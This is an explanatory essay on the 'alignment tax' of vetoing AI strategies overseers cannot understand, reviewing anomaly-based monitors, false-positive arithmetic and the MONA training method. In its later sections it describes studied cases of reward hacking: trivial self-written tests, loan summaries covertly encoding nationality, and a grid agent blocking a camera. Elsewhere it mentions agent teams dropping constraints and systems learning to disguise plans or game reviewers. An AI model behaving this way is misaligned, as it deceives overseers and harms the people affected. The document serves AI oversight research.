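# Competitive costs of vetoing strategies that overseers cannot understand

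## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Some organizations now delegate operating decisions to AI systems while people keep the right to veto the systems' proposals. If those people veto every plan they cannot understand, they will block some harmful plans but also some good ones, which a competitor with a looser rule may adopt to its advantage. Writers on AI safety have discussed the general form of this problem since at least 2017, mostly under the name "alignment tax". The problem affects how much human oversight of AI can survive economic and military competition.

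A hypothetical supermarket chain uses AI systems to set prices, choose suppliers and schedule deliveries, while a dozen managers set targets and supervise. The systems propose selling about four hundred products at a loss in certain towns, dropping two suppliers the chain has used for twenty years and signing short contracts with eleven small ones. They forecast higher profit. When the managers ask why the plan should work, the systems explain at length how demand for thousands of products moves together across regions and weeks. The managers can check any single figure, but none of them can tell whether the whole plan is sound. They refuse it because it resembles nothing the chain has done before and they suspect that the systems have begun to pursue something other than what the managers want. A rival chain, whose managers ask fewer questions, adopts a similar plan and a year later sells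 the same goods for less.

The managers may still have been right, despite the rival's one good year. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, a 2022 essay on how the training of AI systems could go wrong, describes a very similar trade-off. In it, people notice that a system has improved the daily efficiency of a company's supply chain, but not that it has weakened the chain's resistance to rare shortages.

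### Terms

An *AI-run organization* is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI systems make most operating decisions and people set goals and supervise. An *overseer* is the person or body entitled to approve or refuse what the AI systems propose. In this example the overseers are the managers, but elsewhere they could be a board or a commanding officer. The managers feared *drift*, a gradual departure of an organization's conduct from what the people in charge intend. They looked for it by *anomaly-based detection*, flagging the plan because it differed from precedent and expectation, without showing that it would cause harm. Then they used a *veto*, a refusal that stops a proposed strategy. They could instead have used a weaker form of the same power by delaying the plan, passing it up to the board or trying it in three towns. If the plan was good, their refusal was a *false positive*,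 a good strategy flagged as drift.

An *illegible strategy* is a plan whose merits the overseer cannot judge before its results are in, even after a reasonable explanation. Illegibility depends on the overseer, so a plan may be illegible to a store manager but clear to an econometrician. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates legibility, which means that people can understand an AI agent's decisions, from auditability, which means that they can reconstruct its actions. A strategy can be illegible and still auditable, as it was for the supermarket's managers, who had every figure on file.

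A long and fluent explanation does not make a plan legible either. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) offers a stricter test, developed for language models that solve mathematical problems. It calls a model's solutions checkable if there is some checker that always accepts the model's correct solutions (completeness) and never accepts a wrong answer, whatever argument is given for it (soundness). The supermarket's problem is mostly with soundness. If the systems could have written an equally impressive account of a ruinous plan, their account of this one gives the managers no ground for approving it.

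Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, who used an earlier version of this test in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), caution that checkability does not capture everything people want from legibility. It leaves out purpose, for example. In research on robot planning, including *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), behaviour is legible when it reduces an observer's doubt about what the robot is trying to do. An overseer watching for drift needs this kind of legibility too. The managers wanted to know both whether the plan would raise profit and whether raising profit was its purpose.

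Overseers refuse plans for other reasons too, and the remedies differ. If the systems had concealed the supplier contracts, the plan would have been secret, and disclosing the contracts would have fixed that. A national delivery timetable is merely complex. It has too many parts for one person to hold in mind, but a team with a month and the right software can finish checking that every lorry, driver and loading bay is free when needed. Checking the pricing plan has no such end point, because the plan could still fail even if every figure in it were correct. If the systems had proposed doubling the price of bottled water ahead of a storm, the managers would have fully understood the plan and refused it because they disliked it. That refusal would also cost money, but it would not be an error of detection, because overseers are there to make such judgements.

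In practice, the boundaries between complex, illegible and secret plans are not fixed. A complex plan becomes illegible if managers have an afternoon to study it instead of a month, so the speed of decisions matters as well as their difficulty. A secret plan can look illegible if a system that could explain it plainly gives a confusing answer, and managers may be unable to tell which kind of plan it is.

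### The four claims

The argument that vetoes of this kind carry a competitive cost has four steps:

1. Some of the best strategies open to an AI-run organization will be illegible to its overseers.
2. Overseers who rely on anomaly-based detection will refuse those strategies.
3. The refusals cost the organization enough to matter.
4. Competition turns that cost into defeat for the organization or into weaker oversight.

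The conclusion needs all four claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center, makes a theoretical case for the first claim. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network until its predictions fit the data, keeps whatever adjustments work, whereas people extend their understanding by steps they can follow, such as arguments and experiments. The report finds no reason to expect both processes to need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might take far less effort to train than a model that can break down and explain why a particular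 protein folds as it does. The report presents this as a plausible intuition and does not base it on measurements. The claim is false if AI systems can put their reasons into human terms with little extra effort. It could also be true in biology but not in the grocery trade.

The second claim is less obvious than it sounds. Overseers may approve a small price change for reasons nobody can follow, because it looks ordinary, and a startling plan may have a simple explanation. There is some evidence that strangeness and illegibility go together. In an experiment in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), people saw a robot's opening moves on a grid and guessed its goal, such as fetching coffee or mail. The results were consistent with the hypothesis that moves which defy an observer's expectations are also less informative about the goal. However,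 a robot's errand is very different from a pricing plan, and the claim depends as much on what overseers do after they notice something odd, since they might run a trial in three towns rather than refuse the plan.

The third claim raises the question of how much a veto rule helps or hurts overall. That depends on how many good plans the overseers refuse and what each was worth, weighed against the bad plans the same rule stops. A complication is *external loss*, the part of a bad strategy's harm that falls on others rather than on the organization that adopted it. If the supermarket's plan had bankrupted its small suppliers or emptied the shelves in a shortage, farmers and customers would have borne much of the damage. A veto can therefore benefit society even when it hurts the firm that exercises it.

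That gap provides much of the support for the fourth claim, because rivals compete on their own gains and losses. A firm that keeps its veto may lose customers, and a firm that fears this may loosen its veto beforehand, so oversight can weaken even if no firm has lost business. In *race dynamics*, each competitor cuts precautions because it expects to lose to rivals who do. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an essay on the burden of precautions, explains that this fear can prevail because, before anything has gone wrong, a faster rival or the possibility that the precaution is unnecessary is easier to picture than the harm. The claim fails where every competitor must keep the same veto, where a firm has profits to spare, or where the rival's unreadable plans turn out badly soon enough for others to notice.

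### From "alignment tax" to the cost of a veto

An *alignment tax* is what people give up in performance, time or money to keep an AI system, or an AI-run organization, doing what they intend. The idea is older than the phrase. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, set it out in 2017 in *Aligning adds time*. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computers, one that hurries but takes care to build an AI that does what people intend, and one that cuts every corner. He predicted that the careful project would need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. He had no data on AI projects and argued from analogies, such as NASA software that cost a hundred times as much per line as ordinary code. Several of the delays he listed are costs of oversight in the sense used here, including longer chains of approval and a human in the loop for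 every major event, which limits the whole project to the human's pace.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The *Alignment Tax* entry on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless, so the choice is between deploying an unaligned system and deploying none. The entry also reports Christiano's two responses, finding the will to pay the tax or developing methods that reduce it. An organization whose veto puts it at a competitive disadvantage has the same two options.

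By January 2023 Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, had divided the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If a safer model must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer to match the old one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the computation, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike wrote 40 percent, which is corrected in *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong page about his post.) He thought even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily and no common standard binds the sellers.

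Leike also knew of cases where the alignment tax was negative. Human evaluators preferred answers from a small version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to answers from the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. The September 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses the possibility in general terms. If making plans understandable also made them better, the third claim would fail.

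Kirchner and colleagues introduced a narrower term, *legibility tax*, in 2024. It is the accuracy a model loses when its training rewards solutions that a weaker checker can verify, compared with training for correct answers alone.

Cotra had already connected the tax with explanation. In her essay *Without specific countermeasures*, a company called Magma trains a single powerful model, Alex, largely by rewarding what human evaluators judge to be good. In an appendix, Cotra considers the obvious safeguard of making Alex justify its actions to humans. She expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where demonstrations are easy and decisive. She expects much less of it in economics or policy, where the evidence leaves room for interpretation and bad arguments often persuade clever people. A supermarket's pricing plan belongs with economics. Some researchers hope to break hard claims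 into smaller ones until each is easy to judge. Even if they succeed, Cotra writes, the method may need more computation or data than plain training on human feedback, since it could prove "much easier to acquire knowledge than to explain or justify it to humans". She suggests that developers might then be under pressure to "cut corners" and leave the justification out. She also assumes a race between AI companies, but as a simplification that she does not claim to believe.

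Cotra was comparing ways to train one AI system. To get explanations, Magma would largely need more computation during training. For a whole organization like the supermarket, the burden comes with every decision, because it gives up plans and spends weeks on questions. A developer cuts corners by choosing a less demanding training method, while a manager does so by signing a plan she does not understand, which can happen even in firms that have never trained a model.

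Overseers can tell themselves that results will show whether they were right. Cotra expects them to rely on results later in her story, once copies of Alex run Magma's research. Magma's staff can then no longer judge how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make, so they fall back on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. Profit is a flawed test for drift because it leaves out losses that fall outside the company and is known only after the decision.

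An organization of many AI systems may also behave differently from any one of them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents that had different roles, communicated and worked toward a common goal. Over twelve tasks, ten consultancy briefs and two software projects, the teams on average did better on business goals but followed the model developer's rules of conduct less closely. Agents working on narrow sub-problems dropped constraints that applied to the whole task. In the consultancy, when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped writing to them and carried on. The researchers chose tasks that set profit against ethics, so the gap may be smaller in everyday business, and they do not claim that every model shows it. The result still gives the supermarket's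 managers a reason to suspect drift even if each of their systems has passed its own tests. Unlike in Cotra's example of a single model, there may also be no agent that could explain the whole plan to a manager, because each has worked on only a fragment of it.

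## How a veto on unusual strategies works and what each mistaken refusal costs

The supermarket's managers refused the pricing plan because it looked strange. An organization whose AI systems make thousands of proposals a week needs a procedure for refusing what looks strange, and computer security has had one, called anomaly detection, since the 1980s. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) contrasts it with the other main strategy, which is to list known attacks in advance and search for them.

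### The steps from baseline to refusal

The procedure starts from a *baseline*, a record of normal conduct. For the supermarket, this might be three years of price changes, supplier contracts and delivery routes. Monitors for AI agents (programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks) start in much the same way. *TraceAegis* (2025), for example, extracts stable units of behaviour from an agent's runs and checks conduct against the conditions attached to those units.

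Axelsson noted that an attacker can gradually train a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Drift is gradual by definition, so it can shift a baseline in the same way without an attacker. If the chain updates its baseline every month, slow drift comes to count as normal, but if it freezes the baseline, every legitimate improvement since then counts as unusual.

Overseers then need to measure how far a plan is from normal. If the chain sells about 40 products at a loss in a typical week, with a standard deviation of 15, a plan to sell 400 at a loss is (400 − 40) / 15 = 24 standard deviations from normal. For AI agents, the survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists signs of abnormal behavior that include unexpected sequences of tool use, unusual resource use and output that departs from expected patterns.

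The overseers then choose a threshold and flag any proposal that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more drift but also flags more good plans. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) illustrates how steep this trade-off can be. One version of its monitor, which mainly detects agents stuck in loops, caught 95.5 percent of failed runs, and about 86 percent of its alarms were correct. A stricter version raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3 percent of failures.

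A flag leads to review, which ends in approval, a veto or one of the veto's weaker forms.

Companies that sell AI coding agents already use procedures like this to check single commands, though not strategies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes one for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Reading a file needs no approval. A fast classifier, told to block when in doubt, checks riskier actions, and a slower one that reasons step by step rechecks whatever the first one flags. If the slower one also flags the action, the agent gets a refusal with a reason and tries another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. The classifiers never see the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one could lead them to a bad decision. The supermarket's managers had the same difficulty with their systems' long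 account of the pricing plan.

These classifiers compare actions with a list of dangers and with the user's request, so they are not pure anomaly detectors. But one of Anthropic's rules comes close to anomaly detection, because under it anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

### Why strangeness is a poor guide to harm

Nothing in the distance score measures harm. The 400 loss-making products would score 24 whether the plan was brilliant or ruinous.

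Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the gap in a setting simple enough for them to know which changes were harmful. They scripted operations like those AI agents carry out on computer infrastructure, such as releasing a data snapshot for use, and altered something just before each operation took effect. Some alterations made the operation unsafe, such as one that caused the snapshot to fail a validation test. Others were harmless, such as a new entry in an audit record. A guard that reacted to any change blocked all of the harmless cases, one that reacted only to changes in the relevant record blocked 80 percent of them, and one that checked the safety conditions themselves blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe operation of the kinds covered by those conditions.

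The third guard missed all five additional hazards that the researchers had placed outside its conditions, which weakens the otherwise clear case for choosing it. The best reason for overseers to look for unusual strategies is that nobody can write a condition for a harm nobody has thought of. Axelsson likewise saw promise in anomaly detection for catching novel attacks. But anomaly detection also flags good strategies that nobody foresaw.

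Vetoing unusual strategies costs a firm more as AI systems get better at finding strategies. A weak planning system mostly proposes variations on what the firm already does, so the veto blocks few of its good plans. A stronger system finds good plans that differ more from past practice. If the baseline and the threshold for a veto stay the same, the veto blocks more of these plans, even though none of them has become more dangerous.

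No one has directly measured this effect for business strategies, but tests of coding agents offer a hint. Anthropic tested its full system on 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took for the company's own employees, and the system blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same system on tasks they had made deliberately ambiguous, for instance about how much the agent was supposed to change. The classifier blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless actions it examined. Ambiguity is not the same as novelty, but the false-positive rate clearly depends on the detector's inputs as well as on the detector. Axelsson suspected that some earlier tests had hidden this. In a large American military evaluation, detectors raised no more false alarms when the attacks were new, which he thought might be because the harmless traffic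 had stayed the same.

The judgement is even harder with groups of agents. The survey of vulnerabilities lists distinguishing coordination faults from ordinary specialization as an open problem. If the supermarket's systems divided their work in a new way, the change could be an improvement or a fault, and the record of which system did what could look the same in either case.

### When the veto pays

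A simple formula sets the harm that a veto prevents against what it costs. It uses six quantities:

- *p*, the share of proposals that have drifted
- *t*, the detection rate, or share of drifted proposals that the procedure flags
- *f*, the false-positive rate, or share of good proposals that it flags
- *g*, the gain from a good strategy over the best alternative the overseers can understand
- *L*, the loss from a drifted strategy
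- *c*, the cost of reviewing one flag

If overseers refuse everything flagged, the veto pays when

*p·t·L* > (1 − *p*)·*f·g* + *c*·[*p·t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]

The left side is the loss avoided per proposal. The right side is the gains given up on good strategies plus the cost of reviewing the share of proposals that are flagged.

In an illustrative example, AI systems make 1,000 proposals, 10 of which have drifted. The procedure flags 80 percent of the drifted proposals (8) and 20 percent of the good ones (198), so only about 4 percent of its 206 flags are right. The veto refuses every flagged proposal. If each good proposal would have gained 1 unit and each review uses 0.05, the mistaken refusals lose 198 units and the reviews use another 10.3. That is about 26 units for each drifted proposal stopped, so the veto is worthwhile only if a drifted proposal would have lost more than that.

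If the systems become more inventive and *f* rises to 0.6, the overseers refuse 594 good plans and the break-even loss rises to about 78. The table gives this case and a few others.

| Case | *p* | *t* | *f* | Drifted plans stopped | Good plans refused | Flags that are right | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 26 |
| More inventive systems | 1% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 8 | 594 | 1% | 78 |
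| Inventive systems, higher threshold | 1% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 198 | 2% | 52 |
| Drift more common | 5% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 190 | 17% | 5 |
| Drift rarer | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.4% | 262 |

If the novelty scores of good plans follow a bell curve, a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations is enough to raise *f* from 0.2 to 0.6. The overseers can raise the threshold by the same amount, which brings *f* back to 0.2. But if drifted plans look no stranger than before, and their scores follow a curve of the same width, they will catch only 40 percent of those plans. The break-even loss is then 52, twice what it was at the start. The overseers lose less if drifted plans also become stranger as the systems improve.

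So far, review has only added expense. If reviewers could recognize and approve nine in ten good plans while still stopping the 8 drifted ones, the break-even loss would fall from 26 to less than 4. By definition, they cannot do this with an illegible strategy, so the organization pays for the review and then refuses the plan anyway. Most of the veto's cost in this example therefore comes from illegibility. A competent review would approve most plans that were only strange.

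The result is also sensitive to *g*, which should be the average gain on the good plans that overseers refuse, not on all good plans. If the strangest good plans are worth twice as much as the rest, so that *g* is 2, the break-even loss is about 51. If they beat the understandable alternative by only a tenth of a unit, the break-even loss is less than 4. Someone who doubts that vetoes sacrifice much could dispute the value of *g* and accept every other number in the example.

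This kind of veto is also a poor choice when losses are very large. In the starting example, it still lets two drifted plans through. If each would lose more than about 391 units, the organization does better to refuse every proposal and keep to what it understands. The veto therefore beats both refusing nothing and refusing everything only when *L* is between 26 and 391. With *f* at 0.6, that range shrinks to between 78 and 183, and it vanishes when *f* equals *t*, because a flag then carries no information. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a developer's blog post, reports a similar result from research on AI systems that review changes to software. When accepting a bad change counted as ten times as bad as refusing a good one, every version of the reviewer ended up refusing everything.

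OpenAI uses nearly the same calculation for an AI system that comments on code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues want the probability that a comment is right, times the cost it saves, to exceed the cost of checking it plus the probability that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm. They accept missing some real errors to reduce false alarms, since people stop using a tool that raises too many. A bad comment on code wastes a few minutes, while a mistaken veto can lose the whole gain from a strategy. That might be a reason for more restraint with vetoes, except that *L* can also be far larger.

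### The base-rate problem

The procedure in the example catches 80 percent of drifted plans, but 96 of every 100 plans it flags are good, because good plans outnumber drifted ones by 99 to 1. Axelsson explained this effect with a medical test that is 99 percent accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber ill people who test positive. Most people ignore how rare the condition is when they judge such a result, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

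He applied this to a small computer installation that produces a million log entries a day. If two intrusions a day leave ten entries each, 20 of those entries are suspicious. Suppose a detector caught all 20 but also raised a false alarm on one harmless entry in 100,000. About two thirds of its alarms would be right. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless entries, only about 2 percent would be. The few anomaly detectors for which he had results raised false alarms at rates several orders of magnitude above what his example required. He concluded that how well a detector suppresses false alarms limits its usefulness more than how well it recognizes intrusions.

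The same arithmetic applies to monitors of AI agents. *StepShield* (2026) compared detectors on a set of agent runs in which 8.1 percent were rogue. The best detector, a language model acting as judge, caught 95.4 percent of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6 percent of the harmless ones, so about 60 percent of its alerts were correct. A detector that matched fixed patterns caught 86 percent of the rogue runs but flagged 78 percent of the harmless ones, so 91 percent of its alerts were false. If only 1 percent of runs were rogue, as in the example above, only about 15 percent of the language model's alerts would be correct.

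Other recent results vary widely. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a set of general rules caught 70.1 percent of successful attacks in recorded agent runs but flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs, a rate the paper calls too high for deployment. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for runs in which an agent wrongly reports success. When it flagged one run in ten, the detector found 72 percent of these runs, and half of its flags were false alarms. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, 86 percent of the monitor's alarms were right, but most of the runs it monitored had failed. The paper reports a lift of 1.02, which on the usual definition means that an alarm was right only 2 percent more often than a random pick from the same runs.

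A second check can reduce false positives. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitor for groups of agents, classifies each anomaly after detecting it, which cut the false-positive rate by about 60 percent on average. In the illustrative example, the same cut would lower the break-even loss from 26 to about 10 if no true detections were lost. Anthropic's second classifier reduced false positives from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. Both second checks could use information beyond how unusual the behavior was. It is unclear what a second check would examine in a strategy whose merits nobody can assess.

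False alarms also wear out the people who answer them, so *f* and *t* are not independent. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but he cited research on the control rooms of power stations and mills suggesting that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it sells, but neither fact easily explains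 the decline over a session. A veto procedure that sends 206 flags to the same few managers may not keep its 80 percent detection rate for long.

The same publication suggests that people treat larger decisions differently. Users of Claude Code refused 3 percent of requests to run a command but 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, though some of the plan refusals were probably requests for changes. A strategy is more like a plan than a command, so overseers may be more attentive than the testers were, and may also refuse far more often than the figures for commands suggest.

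### Which of these numbers anyone knows

Of the six quantities, only the cost of a review is easy to find, because it shows up in salaries and working hours.

The share of drifted proposals, *p*, is probably small, but nobody knows how small. In March 2026, the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on five months of monitoring at OpenAI, which covered tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. About 1,000 conversations, less than one in 10,000, set off alerts of moderate severity. Many of these were deliberate tests by staff, and none reached the highest level. If drifted proposals were as rare as those alerts and the other numbers stayed the same, the break-even loss would be over 2,600. But the count includes only what the monitor noticed, so an organization whose drift always escaped detection would have the same record as one with no drift.

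Estimating *t* requires examples of what is to be detected. Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent, and those cases were familiar kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures, but nobody could have calculated a detection rate for them before they occurred.

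Rare events can also prevent a careful live test from measuring how accurate a monitor is. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) tested a monitor in a working agent system, using evaluation rules fixed in advance. The monitor raised no alarms in twelve days, so the share of its alarms that were correct was undefined, and under those rules the paper could not report a figure.

For commands, people can measure *f* by checking whether the ones the system blocked were harmless. This is harder for strategies, because nobody finds out what a refused strategy would have done. The supermarket learned a little only because a rival with different stores tried a similar plan. The gain *g* is hard to measure for the same reason. The loss *L* is hard to estimate because the worst drifted strategies are likely to be rare and unlike one another, which makes an average over past cases a poor guide to the next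 one, and because part of the loss may fall on outsiders who never report it to the firm.

Despite these gaps, the formula can still show which beliefs a veto depends on. In the starting example, keeping the veto makes sense only if the overseer believes that a drifted strategy loses more than 26 times what a good one gains. Some overseers would readily agree, such as one at a power company where a bad plan could black out a city, but the owner of a chain of shoe shops might doubt it.

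### Delay, and strategies that nobody proposes

The formula counts only refusals, but delay also reduces the gain from every flagged plan, including those that overseers finally approve. If a plan's advantage would last ten weeks and review takes two, a fifth of its gain is lost. In the starting example, if the overseers hold flagged plans for two weeks instead of refusing them, the 198 good plans lose about 40 units in total instead of 198. If the wait exposes all 8 drifted plans before they do any damage, the break-even loss falls from 26 to about 6. If it exposes none, the organization loses the 40 units and bears the cost of the reviews, but only postpones the harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer networks on similar grounds, because acting on every alarm is costly when real intruders are rare and ignoring alarms makes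 the detector useless.

Delays add up when decisions are frequent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 720 went beyond the restricted environment in which the agent may act freely, and each would have interrupted a person under manual approval. An AI reviewer refused 7 of them, and the agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those, so 3 reached the user. Anthropic reports that among business customers, users of its automatic approval system complete about 25 percent more software changes. These customers chose to use the system, so part of the difference may come from other ways in which they differ from non-users.

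In both companies' systems, a refused agent usually tries something else within seconds, and Anthropic says a false positive typically leads to a single retry. A refused strategy is seldom so easy to replace, and the supermarket's next-best option was to keep its existing plan.

Refusals also influence what the systems propose next. Trębacz and colleagues, in their 2025 article on code review, warn that a model may learn to satisfy an over-sensitive training check too well and produce overly cautious work, so they keep that check separate from the reviewer that people see. An organization could make the same mistake by training its planning systems on its managers' decisions, or just by letting them read past refusals. The systems would then stop proposing the kinds of plans that managers refuse, including good ones. If they held back another 100 good plans in the starting example, the break-even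 loss would rise from 26 to about 39, and the refusal records would not include the lost value of those plans.

This self-censorship would also remove some drifted plans, which is a benefit. But a system that learns what gets refused can also learn to make a drifted plan look ordinary. OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer and stops the agent after repeated refusals. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could still submit a request that looks harmless. So if the number of flags falls, the managers cannot tell from that alone whether their systems have improved, become overcautious or learned to disguise their plans.

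## How much performance is lost when strategies must be understandable

Firms can seldom measure *g*, the gain they give up by refusing a good strategy. Researchers who study games and AI training can come closer to measuring it by comparing a system's scores when it acts freely with its scores when it must keep to what a person or a weaker program can follow.

### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program won a match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognized it as brilliant only after the game. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training AI systems, states that a human overseer could not have predicted how much the move would help. An expert with a veto over AlphaGo's moves would probably have rejected this one.

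A baffling strategy is relatively easy to trust in Go, because the rules settle who has won and a program can only win more often by playing better. In most other work the score is an imperfect measure of what people want, so a baffling strategy that scores well may be a good one that nobody had discovered, or a bad one so unfamiliar that its score is inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people cannot be relied on to notice when they need to tell the two apart, or to do so correctly. The supermarket's managers had only a profit forecast to help them tell which kind they had.

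Move 37 also doesn't show how often experts would be wrong to veto a move, because people remember it for having worked. To estimate *g* for AlphaGo, someone would have to find every move that experts would have vetoed, replace it with the experts' choice, and count how many more games the program lost.

### Training a system to stay within its overseers' understanding

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Some researchers try to widen that area by giving overseers better tools. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") instead keeps the AI system within it.

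The method changes one part of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts itself to earn more. Ordinarily, training favours the action with the highest value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards expected from later steps, and *γ* is a number no greater than 1 that can give distant rewards less weight. If an odd first step leads to a large reward ten steps later, training reinforces the odd step, whether or not anyone can see the connection. MONA drops all the later rewards and puts a single term in their place:

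*r*₀ + *A*

*A* is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer. If the supermarket had trained its systems this way, the reward for dropping two old suppliers would have been the immediate saving plus whatever benefit the managers expected. Benefits they could not foresee, however large, would have added nothing to the reward.

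MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. It addresses only hacks that need several steps, such as weakening a test and later passing it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA a system has no incentive to influence any reward after the current one. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

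Experiments tested the method in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. For example, if the problem were to determine whether a triangle has two equal sides, the first model could write ten correct tests whose answer is always "true" and pass them with a program that always answers "true".

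With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests of this undemanding kind. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the thorough tests. A manager who saw only the measured rewards would have wrongly concluded that requiring understandable strategies hurt performance. The contrast held across ten training runs. However, the researchers had told the model to program badly so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways. They also did not set out to measure what ordinary training would have achieved with thorough tests from the start, so the result does not show how much performance is lost to understandability when the reward is a reliable measure.

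In the second setting, MONA did reduce performance. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or refused each one using only the rewritten text, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor did not catch. It described a Welsh teacher's finances more favorably than those of an English teacher with the same income, expenses and degree. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's performance fell sharply. The swap did not affect the MONA model, which scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

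On this data, a lender using MONA would have made less money than a rival using the ordinary model. The rival's extra profit would have been real, but it would have come from judging applicants by nationality, which the lender using MONA had tried to prevent. The refused applicants would have suffered a loss that appears in neither lender's accounts.

In the third setting, called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. When random errors were added to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do well, but even with large errors, at some intermediate range they did the task without blocking the camera.

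None of these settings contained a brilliant strategy that the overseer would have missed, so none could show the kind of loss that move 37 represents. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this loss, writing that MONA agents "will also not learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good" and that a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult or impossible for such an agent to learn. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought had limited potential for harm, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

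Two of their theorems help show what determines the size of the loss. If the approval perfectly reflects the long-term value of each action, MONA finds the best possible strategy and no performance is lost. If it instead reflects how well a human expert would do after each action, the system does at least as well as that expert, because it chooses the action that would leave the expert best placed to continue. The loss therefore depends on how well the overseers can judge long-term value, as well as on the system and the task, so the same requirement would reduce performance less with better overseers.

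Letting overseers see the results first would improve their approval but defeat the purpose. The researchers tried a version of this with the loan applications. A fixed copy of the model finished each case, and the quality of its decision served as the approval. The hidden signals about nationality returned. The researchers suggest that overseers could consult a prediction market or a research team before approving a step, but they caution that traders who noticed the hidden signal might correctly bet on a high reward without saying why.

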